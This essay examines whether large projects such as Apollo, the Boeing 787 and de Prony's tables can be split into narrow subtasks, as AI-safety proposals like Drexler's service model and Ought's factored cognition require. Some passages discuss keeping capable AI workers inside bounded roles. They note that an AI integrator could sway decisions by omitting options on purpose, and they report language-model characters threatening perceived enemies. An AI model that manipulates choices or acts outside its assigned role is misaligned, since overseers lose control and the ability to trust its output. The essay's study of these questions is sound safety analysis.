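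Specialists have similar trouble with each other. Wentworth once heard a designer and an engineer argue for half an hour about moving one item to the top of a web page. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down, so only the engineer thought the move would push everything else down. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, he argues that managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers earn so much because they solve such problems. Their high pay is weak evidence that coordination is scarce, since pay also reflects bargaining power and risk.

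His comparison of petrol with expert work is more useful here. A buyer can specify petrol completely by its type, quantity, and time and place of delivery, so many sellers can compete to supply it. Expert work is much harder to specify, and a non-expert often can't tell a good job from a sloppy one. A bounded subtask needs a test of success, and whoever writes that test for expert work may need to know almost as much as whoever does the work.

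In 2022 Wentworth applied this argument to proposals for making AI safe by dividing hard problems among many copies of a system, each of which thinks only briefly. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable products divide labour well. But a plan that divides everything must also divide each subproblem and its parts, so it fails if there is even one that nobody can divide. For example, if a project has 500 subproblems and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are divisible is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

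Wentworth called his post an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered view, and he agreed with a reader who said it was deliberately one-sided. His argument works against a plan in which nobody does a large piece of work, but it is much weaker against a plan that divides most of the work. In the example, about five of the 500 subproblems would be hard to divide, and the project could give each of them to a capable person or a small team. That would be harder if one of the five were fitting everything else together.

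### Leaky abstractions

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who also works on AI safety, argued for that possibility in a comment under Wentworth's post. He thinks all abstractions are what programmers call *leaky*, meaning that any simplified description of a part leaves out details that turn out to matter elsewhere. He had worked on many ten-person engineering teams, and found that the members had to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task overlapped heavily. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100, each spending a tenth of the time.

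In one job, Byrnes often worked on the algorithms, the laser and chip specifications, and the users' requirements, although he wasn't the best person at any of these. He did so because changing an algorithm is sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser. He wrote that such work is very hard unless a great deal of the relevant knowledge is in one brain.

Suppose a team is building a laser rangefinder, and the laser has only half the power its supplier promised, so the reflected signal is half as strong. If most of the noise comes from the detector, averaging *N* pulses reduces it by a factor of √*N*. A program that averages four times as many pulses will therefore restore the original accuracy, provided the user can wait four times as long for a reading. The laser's designers could not find this remedy by working on the laser.

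Teams could still combine their knowledge without any one person having all of it. A board like Apollo's could ask every team what it could do about the weaker laser. But the programmers might say they can do nothing because they have a fixed time limit for each reading, and the people responsible for that limit might say that waiting longer doesn't make a laser stronger. The remedy requires both groups to make changes together. In a project with 50 parts, there are 50 ways to change one part, 1,225 pairs of parts and 19,600 groups of three. Someone with a rough picture of the whole can ignore nearly all of these combinations and try the few that look promising.

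Byrnes's comment is one engineer's account, but many engineers would probably recognise it. He describes ten people who each learned a lot about the others' work, which is better evidence that integration needs overlapping knowledge than that it needs one mind that understands the whole.

### Firms that knew the parts but not the links

Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) examines what happens when the links between components change but the basic ideas behind the components don't. It distinguishes *component knowledge*, such as how to design a fan's motor, from *architectural knowledge*, such as how the motor's size and vibration affect the blade and the housing. A firm that makes large ceiling fans already has most of the component knowledge it needs to make a small portable fan, but its architectural knowledge may mislead it.

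Their main evidence comes from makers of *aligners*, the lithography machines that line up the mask with the wafer. They collected data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technology of lenses, light sources and mechanical stages lasted through five generations of machine, but a different company took the lead with each new generation.

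| Generation | Leader and its share of sales | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | None listed |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

(These are shares of cumulative sales to 1986, when the second steppers were still new.)

Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners in 1973. In a contact aligner, the mask touches the wafer during exposure, which can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. That year Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer, as a proximity aligner does. The mechanism that sets the gap in a contact aligner only separates the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up, so its accuracy hardly matters. In a proximity aligner,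 the mechanism has to hold the mask parallel to the wafer at exactly the right height throughout the exposure. Its accuracy then depends as much on how it fits with the rest of the machine as on its own design.

Kasper made only slight changes to its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, the firm blamed errors in processing, which had been the main source of trouble with its contact aligners. When Canon introduced a better machine, Kasper's engineers judged it by the criteria they used for their own, which suited the previous kind of aligner, and concluded that it was "merely a copy".

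GCA later reacted to Nikon's stepper in the same way. It had organised its engineers by component. They could improve the components, but few were responsible for understanding how the parts interacted. Perkin-Elmer's engineers accurately forecast the progress of individual components, but didn't see that better resists and lenses would together give steppers a decisive advantage.

Henderson and Clark note that other things went wrong at these firms. Kasper, for example, had manufacturing problems and several changes of top management. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to study, so their findings can't show how common such failures are.

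Henderson and Clark's study is good evidence that integration takes knowledge beyond what the component teams need, but it doesn't show that one person must have that knowledge. They argue that much of it lies in an organisation's habits, such as who talks to whom and what information people have learned to ignore. Kasper's designers had an outdated picture of the whole machine, and a single engineer who was confident in a similarly outdated picture could have made the same mistake.

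### Knowing more than the firm makes

Aircraft engine makers buy many of their components from other firms. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, argue that such firms need to understand more than the parts they make. The technologies in a product improve at different rates and affect one another in ways nobody can fully predict. For instance, a new control system might let an engine run closer to its limits and so change what the turbine blades have to withstand. An engine maker that understood only the parts it built would have difficulty noticing this effect.

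*Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) uses patent records and 27 interviews to compare two engine components. The external gearbox used stable technology, and specialised suppliers designed and produced it. The control system changed from hydromechanical parts to digital electronics. Prencipe argues that engine makers manage such changes through *systems integration*, in which one firm sets up and leads a network of suppliers without owning them all. He thinks the most important part of this is combining different kinds of knowledge.

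Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, disputes part of this history. Engine makers had introduced electronic controls gradually before the fully digital systems of the 1980s, and engines and their controls had improved alternately. He therefore rejects Brusoni and colleagues' explanation of why ties between engine makers and their suppliers loosened. His criticism doesn't directly affect their claim that a buyer needs to understand what it buys. *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, a study of Japanese car companies, supports that claim. It finds that when a carmaker outsources the design of a component, the result depends on how much the carmaker itself knows about that component.

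Another carmaker learned this by outsourcing too much. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* describes a company it calls Alpha, which by the mid-1990s had begun outsourcing the design of complete systems such as dashboards and seats. Its managers later tried to pull back from this policy, partly by employing more people who could simulate a car's performance before anyone built a prototype.

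### The Boeing 787

Boeing did something similar with its 787 airliner. It asked suppliers in several countries to design and build whole sections, which its own workers would join together in a few days. Boeing planned to deliver the first aircraft in May 2008 but delivered it 40 months late, in September 2011.

The first 787 that Boeing unveiled, in July 2007, was largely an empty shell held together by many temporary fasteners. Suppliers had delivered sections without all their wiring and other systems, and Boeing's assembly workers had to finish them. In 2009 a load test showed that the aircraft needed strengthening where the wings met the fuselage. Two suppliers' work met there, as Mitsubishi had built the wings and Fuji had built the central box that joined them.

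Jim Albaugh, who took over Boeing's airliner business in 2009, later said that the company had given work to firms with no experience of that kind of technology and had not supervised them enough. He thought recovering had cost Boeing more than keeping the key work closer to home would have. Boeing sent engineers to help suppliers, opened a centre to monitor their production, and bought the South Carolina factory that made the rear fuselage.

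Not all of the delay came from poor integration. Large composite structures were new, fasteners were scarce, and Boeing's machinists went on strike for eight weeks in 2008. The wing problem might have occurred even if one firm had made both parts. But Boeing clearly thought it had handed over too much of the knowledge and control it needed. It responded by having many more of its own people follow the work and intervene, and this didn't require any single engineer to understand the entire aircraft.

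### Coordination by calculation

Some coordination needs very little understanding. The *critical path method* finds a project's shortest possible schedule from the length of each task and the tasks that must come before it. Suppose building a small satellite takes five tasks. The last column shows how many weeks each task can slip without delaying the satellite.

| Task | Weeks | Must follow | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Spare weeks |
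|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the frame | 4 | – | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B. Obtain the battery | 6 | – | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C. Build the frame | 5 | A | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| D. Write the test program | 3 | A | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| E. Assemble and test | 2 | B, C, D | 9 | 11 | 0 |

Assembly can't start until week 9, when the frame is ready, so the project takes 11 weeks. The critical path is A, C and E, because a delay to any of these delays the whole project. The battery can be up to three weeks late without delaying the project. If it is four weeks late, it arrives in week 10, the project takes 12 weeks and the critical path becomes B and E. A computer can calculate this for thousands of tasks without any information about what a satellite is for.

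The US Navy developed a related method, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), in 1958 for Polaris, its submarine-launched missile. To allow for uncertainty, planners using PERT make an optimistic estimate *a*, a most likely estimate *m* and a pessimistic estimate *b* of how long each task will take. They then use (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6 as the expected time. Estimates of 3, 4 and 11 weeks, for example, give an expected time of 5 weeks.

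Harvey Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972) found that PERT had done little to steer the Polaris programme, although many people gave it much of the credit for the programme's success. PERT arrived after the work was well under way, and many of the technical staff and contractors made little use of it. Its main value was political, because it persuaded Congress and the Pentagon that the Navy's managers had the programme under control and could be left alone.

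The calculation can be useful despite Sapolsky's finding. Builders still use critical paths, and DuPont developed its own version at about the same time for chemical plants, where people had a good idea of the tasks and how long they would take. But Polaris is a poor example of a computed schedule replacing managers' judgement. A schedule also can't provide an alternative to the planned project. In the example, the calculation shows that the frame is delaying the satellite, but not that last year's frame would do.

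### Coordination by prices and standards

The economist Friedrich Hayek described another way to coordinate without a central planner in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a mine has closed. People who use tin don't need to know the reason. They see that the price has risen and use less tin, and the makers of substitutes see an opportunity. Each person combines the price with what they know about their own work, and nobody has to collect all of this knowledge in one place.

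Prices can help even people who want the same thing, although economists usually explain prices by people's different interests. A commenter on Wentworth's post described a shared house whose members spent hours each week early in the pandemic negotiating what they could do. They replaced most of their rules with a charge of one dollar per *microcovid*, a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID. They trusted each other to report honestly, so the charge served only to let each member compare the value of an outing with the risk to everyone else.

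An engineering project can use prices in the same way. If managers decide that saving a kilogram is worth $20,000, a team that can save three kilograms for $45,000 should do it, and a team that would have to pay $90,000 for the same saving should not. Neither team needs to know why weight matters. Standards reduce the need for discussion even further. If every supplier uses the same screw thread, the firm that makes the bolts never has to talk to the firm that makes the nuts.

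Both methods have limits that matter for a new machine. Someone has to set the price of a kilogram, which requires a rough model of the whole vehicle. Prices also suit quantities that add up, such as weight or electrical power. The hazards in the Apollo 1 cabin did not simply add up, because each made the others worse. A standard helps most when the industry has already settled how the parts fit together, as the chipmakers had.

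### How hard separate decisions can be

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), by Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein, contains a mathematical result that can look like proof that a project needs one mind. The result concerns decentralised decisions by two or more agents who share a goal but have different information. At each step the agents act, the state of the world changes partly by chance, and each agent receives its own observation. The problem is to decide whether any set of plans can achieve at least a given average score in a fixed number of steps.

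A plan for one agent must specify an action for every possible series of observations. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and see either a red or a green light after each step. A three-step plan covers 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so each agent has 2⁷, or 128, possible plans, and there are 16,384 pairs of plans. With five steps, each plan covers 31 situations, and there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. If one controller can always see the full state of the world, it can avoid this search by working backwards from the last step. When the agents see different things, the best action for one depends on what the other may have seen and what it would then do.

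Bernstein and his co-authors proved that the problem is complete for a class called NEXP, even with only two agents, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. If a widely held conjecture is true, no method can solve every case even in exponential time. Coordination can therefore be extremely hard even for agents with identical goals, and removing office politics would not be enough to make it easy.

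The result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that a typical engineering project is nearly this hard. A project with weak links between its parts may be much easier. The result also concerns the best possible plan, but later work showed that guaranteeing a nearly optimal plan is just as hard in the worst case. And the agents in the model can't freely tell each other what they have seen. If they could, they would have the same information and could act as one controller.

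The result also doesn't compare projects with and without a planner, because the person or program solving the problem has a complete model of it from the start. Even a brilliant planner would face the same difficulty if they had to write instructions for workers with separate information. So the result supports letting workers talk to each other more than it supports putting one mind in charge of them.

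### Understanding the whole without pursuing its goal

The person who understands how a project fits together need not be the person who pursues its goal. Houbolt understood the Moon mission without running it. Groves ran the bomb programme but relied on scientists to interpret new measurements.

An AI integrator could similarly have a detailed model of the whole project and no goal for it. Suppose a satellite's battery turns out to be two kilograms heavier than planned, and an engineer asks the integrator what this affects. It might answer that the satellite is now one kilogram too heavy for its rocket, and that its centre of mass is four millimetres outside the permitted range. This is close to a bounded subtask, because engineers can check both claims without considering what the satellite is for. They would find it harder to check that the integrator had found every conflict. People could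 then choose between a smaller battery, a lighter camera and a larger rocket, and that choice does depend on what the satellite is for.

To suggest a remedy such as the lighter camera, the integrator would also have to search for changes that would bring the satellite back within its limits and predict the results of each. That is much of what agentic cognition involves, and Byrnes's laser problem needs the same kind of search. But the integrator can stop once it has listed the options. It doesn't have to order the camera, or look for a way around the engineers if they reject all of its suggestions.

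Whoever draws up a list of options has some control over the decision. Low's board approved 79 per cent of the changes it considered, largely because other people had already removed the ones they thought unnecessary. An integrator that left out good options, whether by mistake or on purpose, could determine the outcome even if people made every formal choice. A second integrator working independently from the same data might reveal some of these omissions, although two copies of one system could easily miss the same thing.

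An integrator that only answers questions also depends on people to ask the right ones. The Army officers at Oak Ridge, for example, didn't know to ask about water. Managers could avoid this by telling the integrator to check every change against every other part and report any conflict. It would need no goal of its own, but it would need access to nearly all of the project's information, which Groves gave to almost nobody.

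## The objection that project workers are themselves general agents

Everyone who worked on these projects, from Groves to the trainees at Oak Ridge, could do far more than their job required. They could talk, plan, notice that something was wrong and work out what to do about it. The projects therefore show that general agents can divide a large piece of work among themselves, but not that systems without those abilities could do the pieces.

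A critic can accept everything in the record about narrow jobs and still make this objection. A project could have a thousand job descriptions, each for a bounded subtask, yet depend on a thousand people who each do a little more than their description requires.

Richard Ngo came close to this objection more than two years before his conversation with Yudkowsky. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply to Drexler's report, he points out that humans, the only general intelligences we know of, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals, and that they use mostly the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many AI services need the same faculties, he thinks it would be more efficient to build one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly. That system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

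Ngo uses his own reply as an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time, and he kept revising that impression. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He sums up his view as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

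The objection is too strong if it covers tasks of every size, because general ability can come from very simple parts. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) interprets the Church–Turing thesis, a basic principle of computer science, as implying that any general capability is a composition of a very large number of specialised operations. Each logic circuit in a processor, for example, performs one fixed operation. But nobody could divide a bomb project into logic operations by hand. Managers divide the work into pieces about the size of a job, and the objection is that pieces of that size need general agents.

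### Doing only what the instructions say

In a *work-to-rule*, staff protest by doing exactly what their instructions require and nothing more. This would have no effect if the instructions covered everything the work needed. In July 1968, a new union of American air traffic controllers told its members to keep strictly to the official distances between aircraft. Long delays followed, partly because the airports were already congested that summer.

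Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, had a long dispute with its American workers in the 1990s. After a failed strike, many returned without a contract and began working to rule. The political scientist James C. Scott writes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that they followed the engineers' official procedures instead of the quicker methods they had devised. In *Labour Unrest and the Quality of Production* (2008), the economist Alexandre Mas used auction prices to compare machines, and found that those from the plants in dispute resold for about 5 per cent less than comparable ones. Working to rule can't account for the whole difference, because the dispute also involved further strikes, temporary replacements and a good deal of anger.

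Scott argues more broadly that every formal plan is "parasitic on informal processes" that the plan doesn't mention and can't create. He describes East German factories that relied on two kinds of employee outside the official scheme. One improvised repairs to keep old machinery running. The other used factory money to collect soap powder, wine and other goods that kept well, and bartered them for missing parts. The second employee did just what Barnett and Gillen's rocket designer does when a steel supplier fails.

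These cases show that the instructions people had were not enough, but they don't show that nobody could have written better ones. Managers write for readers with common sense, so they leave out what they expect them to supply, and strikers choose to follow the rules that will do the most damage. A firm whose workers could only follow instructions would write them more carefully. How much this would help depends on how tightly coupled the work is.

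### What weapons designers had not written down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, examines how much of nuclear weapons design had been written down. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed dozens of current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The laboratories had archives, textbooks and very large computer programs, but the programs only approximated an explosion. Designers still had to judge which simplifications mattered and how far a new design could safely differ from the ones they had tested. They learned to make these judgments from experience and from older designers.

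MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if everyone with this knowledge retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. A later generation could build them again, but would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

They also compare later bomb projects with the first one. Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet project took four years from August 1945 to test a copy. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet it took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947. Los Alamos had held its first test a little over two years after opening. But the later projects spent much of their time producing plutonium, so the comparison is weaker evidence about design than it seems.

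An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s points the other way. Livermore hired a few young physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons, and asked them to design a bomb from published sources. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They never had to build the bomb, which would have required much of the tacit knowledge, but they largely made up for their lack of experience with general ability and time. A narrow system without that experience would have had no general ability to compensate for it.

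Tacit knowledge is not the same as general agency, though. The calutron operators may have had an unwritten feel for their machines, but it was for keeping a needle steady, and a machine can learn a skill like that from examples. The weapons designers' judgement is better evidence for the objection, because it covered new designs and depended on what the weapon was supposed to do.

### De Prony's tables

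In the 1790s the French government wanted new logarithmic and trigonometric tables to go with the metric system. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory and decided to divide the work in the same way. Charles Babbage describes the arrangement in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew some mathematics used these to calculate the starting numbers. Sixty to eighty others, more than 80 per cent of the staff, did the rest using only addition and subtraction.

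The *method of differences* made this possible. Suppose the job is to make a table of cubes. The gaps between successive cubes are 7, 19, 37, 61 and so on. The gaps between those gaps are 12, 18, 24 and so on, rising by 6 each time. A worker who receives the first row below can fill in the others without knowing what a cube is.

| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
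| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 |
| 4 | 64 | 61 | 30 |
| 5 | 125 | 91 | 36 |

To get a new row, the worker adds the first difference to the cube, the second difference to the first difference, and 6 to the second difference. From the last row, for example, the next cube is 125 + 91 = 216.

Logarithms are harder because no order of their differences is exactly constant. If a worker starts at the logarithm of 1,000 and treats the second difference as constant, the result is wrong by about 0.0000001 after ten steps and about 0.00013 after a hundred. The middle group therefore used more orders of differences and supplied fresh starting values at regular intervals. The workers who added and subtracted could also use those values to check their work, since their last line had to match the next starting value.

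Babbage reports that nine-tenths of the lowest group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. He was writing decades later and gives no error counts, so his claim is about as reliable as Nichols's story of the operators who beat the physicists.

The later mechanization of the work is much firmer evidence. Babbage designed the Difference Engine to do the additions. He never finished it, but Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, had a similar machine working by 1853. In the 1930s the British astronomer Leslie Comrie did the same kind of calculation on ordinary accounting machines. At Los Alamos, IBM machines replaced people who each performed a single operation.

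De Prony's workers were general agents, but a set of gears could do the same additions. The gears had no general ability, so the additions can't have required it. The pieces of a human project therefore don't always need a general agent.

This example doesn't answer the objection for the whole of a project. The machines replaced only the lowest group, and somebody still had to choose formulas and decide how far a sheet could run before the errors mattered. A table of logarithms is also unusually easy to divide, because no sheet affects any other and addition is predictable.

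### How often people use the ability they have

De Prony's workers had general ability but didn't use it in their work. *Exercised generality* is the general ability a worker uses in a task, and the objection is only as strong as the amount of it in the jobs that matter. Most jobs involve some, but the amount varies over time. A worker may follow a routine for days, then need general ability when a part doesn't fit.

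Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers, and each has to improvise once a month. With 20 working days in a month, that makes 50 incidents a day. If the workers couldn't improvise but could report each incident to a supervisor who needed ten minutes to deal with it, the supervisors would have about eight hours of extra work a day, enough for one person. If each worker had to improvise once an hour in an eight-hour day, there would be 8,000 incidents a day, and the plant would need 167 extra supervisors. Narrow systems could do nearly all the jobs in the first case, with a general agent on call, but general agents would do a large part of the work in the second.

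This also assumes that a narrow worker can tell when to call for help, as the calutron operators could but the people storing uranium at Oak Ridge could not. Work-to-rule shows that people improvise often enough for managers to notice the loss when they stop. It doesn't show exactly how often they improvise, and it can't show how many problems a purely literal worker would fail to report.

### A capable system in a narrow role

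Drexler's main reply drops the idea that the workers must be narrow. He says in his Alignment Forum post that dividing labour does not divide competence. His scheme, he explains, describes roles and the relations between them, not the systems that fill them, and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. He had already argued in 2019 that a system can have a bounded task without having bounded knowledge. His example is a translator of engineering manuals, which does better work if it understands engineering but still only has to translate the text.

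In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had originally pictured a specialised system for each service. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* describes a similar impression of his report, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task.

The reply is a significant concession, because if the workers can be arbitrarily capable, the history of large projects is no longer evidence that weak or narrow systems could do transformative engineering. Safety then has to come from something other than the workers' inability to do anything else. In terms of Ngo's dilemma, Drexler has chosen powerful services, which Ngo thinks are harder to make safe individually.

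But the concession also makes the history more relevant. A very capable model with a small job is far more like a person with a small job than a set of gears is. It could notice a wrong drawing and ask about it, so the informal repairs that Scott describes might continue. The objection that human workers were general agents is then much weaker against Drexler, because his AI workers may be general too.

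The remaining question is whether general agents would keep to their assigned roles. Most people on the Manhattan Project did, for reasons that included pay, patriotism and the threat of prison, but Fuchs did not. Drexler accepts that language models can readily play characters who pursue goals, and reports that some of these characters have threatened people they took for enemies. He thinks developers could train models for particular roles, and that the structure of the organisation would limit the damage if the training was imperfect. Job descriptions from Oak Ridge provide little evidence for this claim about supervision.

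Ngo thought the hardest role to limit would be an overseer that assigns work to the other services. It would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to follow complicated plans to the end. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, he wrote, their real disagreement was whether the divided overseer could compete with an undivided system.

### Copies of one system compared with people in an organisation

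AI workers might also divide labour better than people do. Wentworth's 2022 post mainly attacked a proposal in which each copy of an AI imitates a person and can pass parts of its question to further copies. He called this an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail as real ones do. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, replied that real bureaucracies differ from it in two important ways: their workers have different interests, even when consciously trying to help, and they are expensive, so organisations have to economise on them.

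Dai had in mind the economic theory of why firms exist, which attributes most waste inside and between organisations to people's differing interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, he said, most of the waste in the theory's models would disappear, and the existence of large firms would be puzzling.

Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same theory. He thought the main difficulty was *credit assignment*, working out whose contribution caused a success or a failure. This is hard even among people with a common goal, because the information is scattered. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the company to succeed, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. *AGIs as collectives* similarly points out that developers can retrain a single AI system on a new objective, but may have no good way to assign credit within a group whose members they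 trained separately.

Wentworth also thought that errors could spread without anyone being selfish. Suppose a million copies work on a question and one in 10,000 comes up with an urgent-sounding but false argument, making 100 such arguments. Each time copies choose what to pass upwards, they are most likely to pick the most persuasive ones, so the person at the top may receive the most persuasive of them all.

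Dai objected that everyone in a human organisation has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve, so experience of such organisations can't show how hard credit assignment would be without that incentive. This seems right, although Wentworth's start-ups suggest that some of the difficulty would remain.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a longer list of differences, and Wentworth answered each.

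| Difference, according to Shah | Wentworth's answer |
|---|---|
| Typical staff don't share the bureaucracy's goals | The proposals mostly use AI that imitates people, so similar problems would arise |
| Copies of one model can share the effort of preparing a way to work together | True, but supporters should then make this central and test it on people |
| The number of copies could far exceed any human organisation | Bureaucracies seem to get worse as they get bigger |
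| Outsiders impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore | Safety rules, such as making every system show its reasoning, might have the same effect |

The second difference is probably the most important. If it takes 100 hours to teach one person an elaborate way of working together, it takes 100,000 hours to teach 1,000 people. With 1,000 copies of one model, developers have to teach it only once. A group of AI systems could therefore use procedures far too elaborate for a human organisation to teach its staff.

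On the first point, Shah replied that developers could train a model to do a task at roughly human level without giving it the rest of a person's desires, and that identical workers should have less office politics anyway. He was less sure about the fourth point. He expected people to correct an AI more carefully than outsiders set rules for a bureaucracy, but he conceded that requiring transparent reasoning might itself be a bad rule.

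Shah and Wentworth each imagined an organisation made up of copies of himself. Shah thought a group of Shahs would do much better than one, provided they had time to develop a way of working. Wentworth thought a small team of Wentworths would also do much better than one, and that a larger group would manage mainly by leaving many of its members unused. He distrusted the exercise because he suspected that most people think a bureaucracy of their own copies would work well, and that most of them are wrong.

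Dai and Shah compare people with AI systems of roughly human ability, so their exchange concerns how well general workers would coordinate. If they are right, a project staffed by copies of a capable model could need less management than Apollo did, but that wouldn't show that narrow workers could do the same project.

### Restricting the workers

The historical record can't settle this, so the way to test the objection is to restrict the workers and see whether the project survives.

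An experimenter can limit how much of their ability workers can use by giving each of them a few minutes, a small piece of the problem and no view of the rest. The workers are still general agents, so a failure would show that small pieces are hard to combine even for people. A success would be harder to interpret, because each worker might have supplied something the instructions left out. With AI systems, the experimenter can also limit the ability itself by using a small model or an ordinary program for each piece. If the project still works, the missing ability wasn't necessary.

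The experimenter has to compare the group with an unrestricted worker who has the same total time, because a group that eventually succeeds may have wasted most of its effort. The experimenter also has to count whoever divided the problem. If someone who understood the whole problem wrote all the instructions, as de Prony's mathematicians did, a success shows only that restricted workers can do the pieces once a general agent has found them.

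## Experiments that gave human workers only small pieces

Between September and November 2018, Ought, a research organisation, asked volunteer programmers to solve problems in relay. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work.

Ought was exploring *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that people can solve hard intellectual problems by dividing them into self-contained questions, and dividing those again until each one is easy. A question is self-contained if someone can answer it without knowing about the larger problem. For example, someone answering a question that is part of a physics problem needn't know that it has to do with physics.

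The hypothesis matters for the proposal that Wentworth called an infinite bureaucracy, which relies on copies of an AI that imitates people. Developers can collect many examples of people working for ten minutes but very few of people working for ten years, so they would train the AI on short pieces of work. The proposal fails if nobody can divide hard thinking into pieces that short.

### Ten minutes on a programming problem

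The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought expected one of its players to need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone.

The 103 programmers started 40 problems, spent a combined 48 hours on them and solved four, with an answer to a fifth that was wrong by only 0.00000001. One person taking 90 minutes per problem could have solved 32 in that time, though this comparison is unfair to the relay because its players spread their time so thinly. Ought had earlier counted 281 turns, or about 70 minutes of work per problem. Fifteen problems had fewer than five turns, and a person working alone might not have finished those either. Some players also couldn't have solved such problems under any conditions. Ought made no rigorous comparison,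 and says only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

In the longest relay, 41 players worked for nearly seven hours in total without reaching an answer. The program had to track which digits a number contained, but one faulty line failed to count the first digit. The fault was still there when the last player finished, probably because ten minutes each was too short to search so much unfamiliar code. A separate test of that part might have exposed it, and Ought lists such tests among the strategies that seemed to help.

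Other relays went well, including three attempts at one problem in which players quickly built on each other's code and got the right answer. One participant remembered sometimes opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task. For instance, one problem needed fast code to check whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. But somebody who understood more of it had to identify this bounded subtask first.

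The share of time spent catching up depends heavily on the length of a turn. Suppose each new player needs eight minutes to read the notes. A ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work, so an hour of new work takes 30 turns, or five hours. A 30-minute turn leaves 22 minutes, so the same hour of new work takes three turns, or at most an hour and a half.

### What Wentworth and Shah made of the relay

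Ben Goldhaber, who ran the relay, didn't think it settled much about factored cognition. The groups found the mathematics problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software.

Wentworth considered the relay a plain failure that anyone who had worked in a company should have expected. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth remembered the turns as lasting about five minutes, though he said he wasn't sure. Ought reported ten-minute turns and described some relays in which the players made cumulative progress, so the participant's experience was probably not typical of all the relays.

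Shah predicted the difficulty before anyone played. He guessed that one especially hard problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 250 hours of work by 1,500 people. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, although he suspected that the fifth player might ignore the first four and just solve it. He would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even with somewhat harder problems. He also thinks that a group needs time to get used to a way of working and adapt it.

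Since both men expected short relays to go badly, the result can't show which of them is right about longer ones. Shah also recalls, without being certain, that Ought chose very hard tests on purpose. Success on such a test would have been strong evidence for factored cognition, but failure is much weaker evidence against it.

Some evidence supports Shah's point about practice. Ought noticed that players usually needed several attempts before they learned to prepare the problem for the next person instead of making as much progress as they could themselves, so it began running relays with regular teams. *Huddler* (Salehi, McCabe and colleagues, 2016) similarly describes familiarity between members as a fundamental condition for effective teams, and hard to achieve when people take online jobs as they come up.

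### Ninety seconds on a reading question

The relay limited players' time but let them read the whole problem if they could read it in ten minutes. Ought's other experiments used a program called Mosaic, which also limited what people saw. A participant received one question and could either answer it or write smaller questions for other people. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions of this with seven to ten participants at a time, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants generally had 90 seconds per turn.

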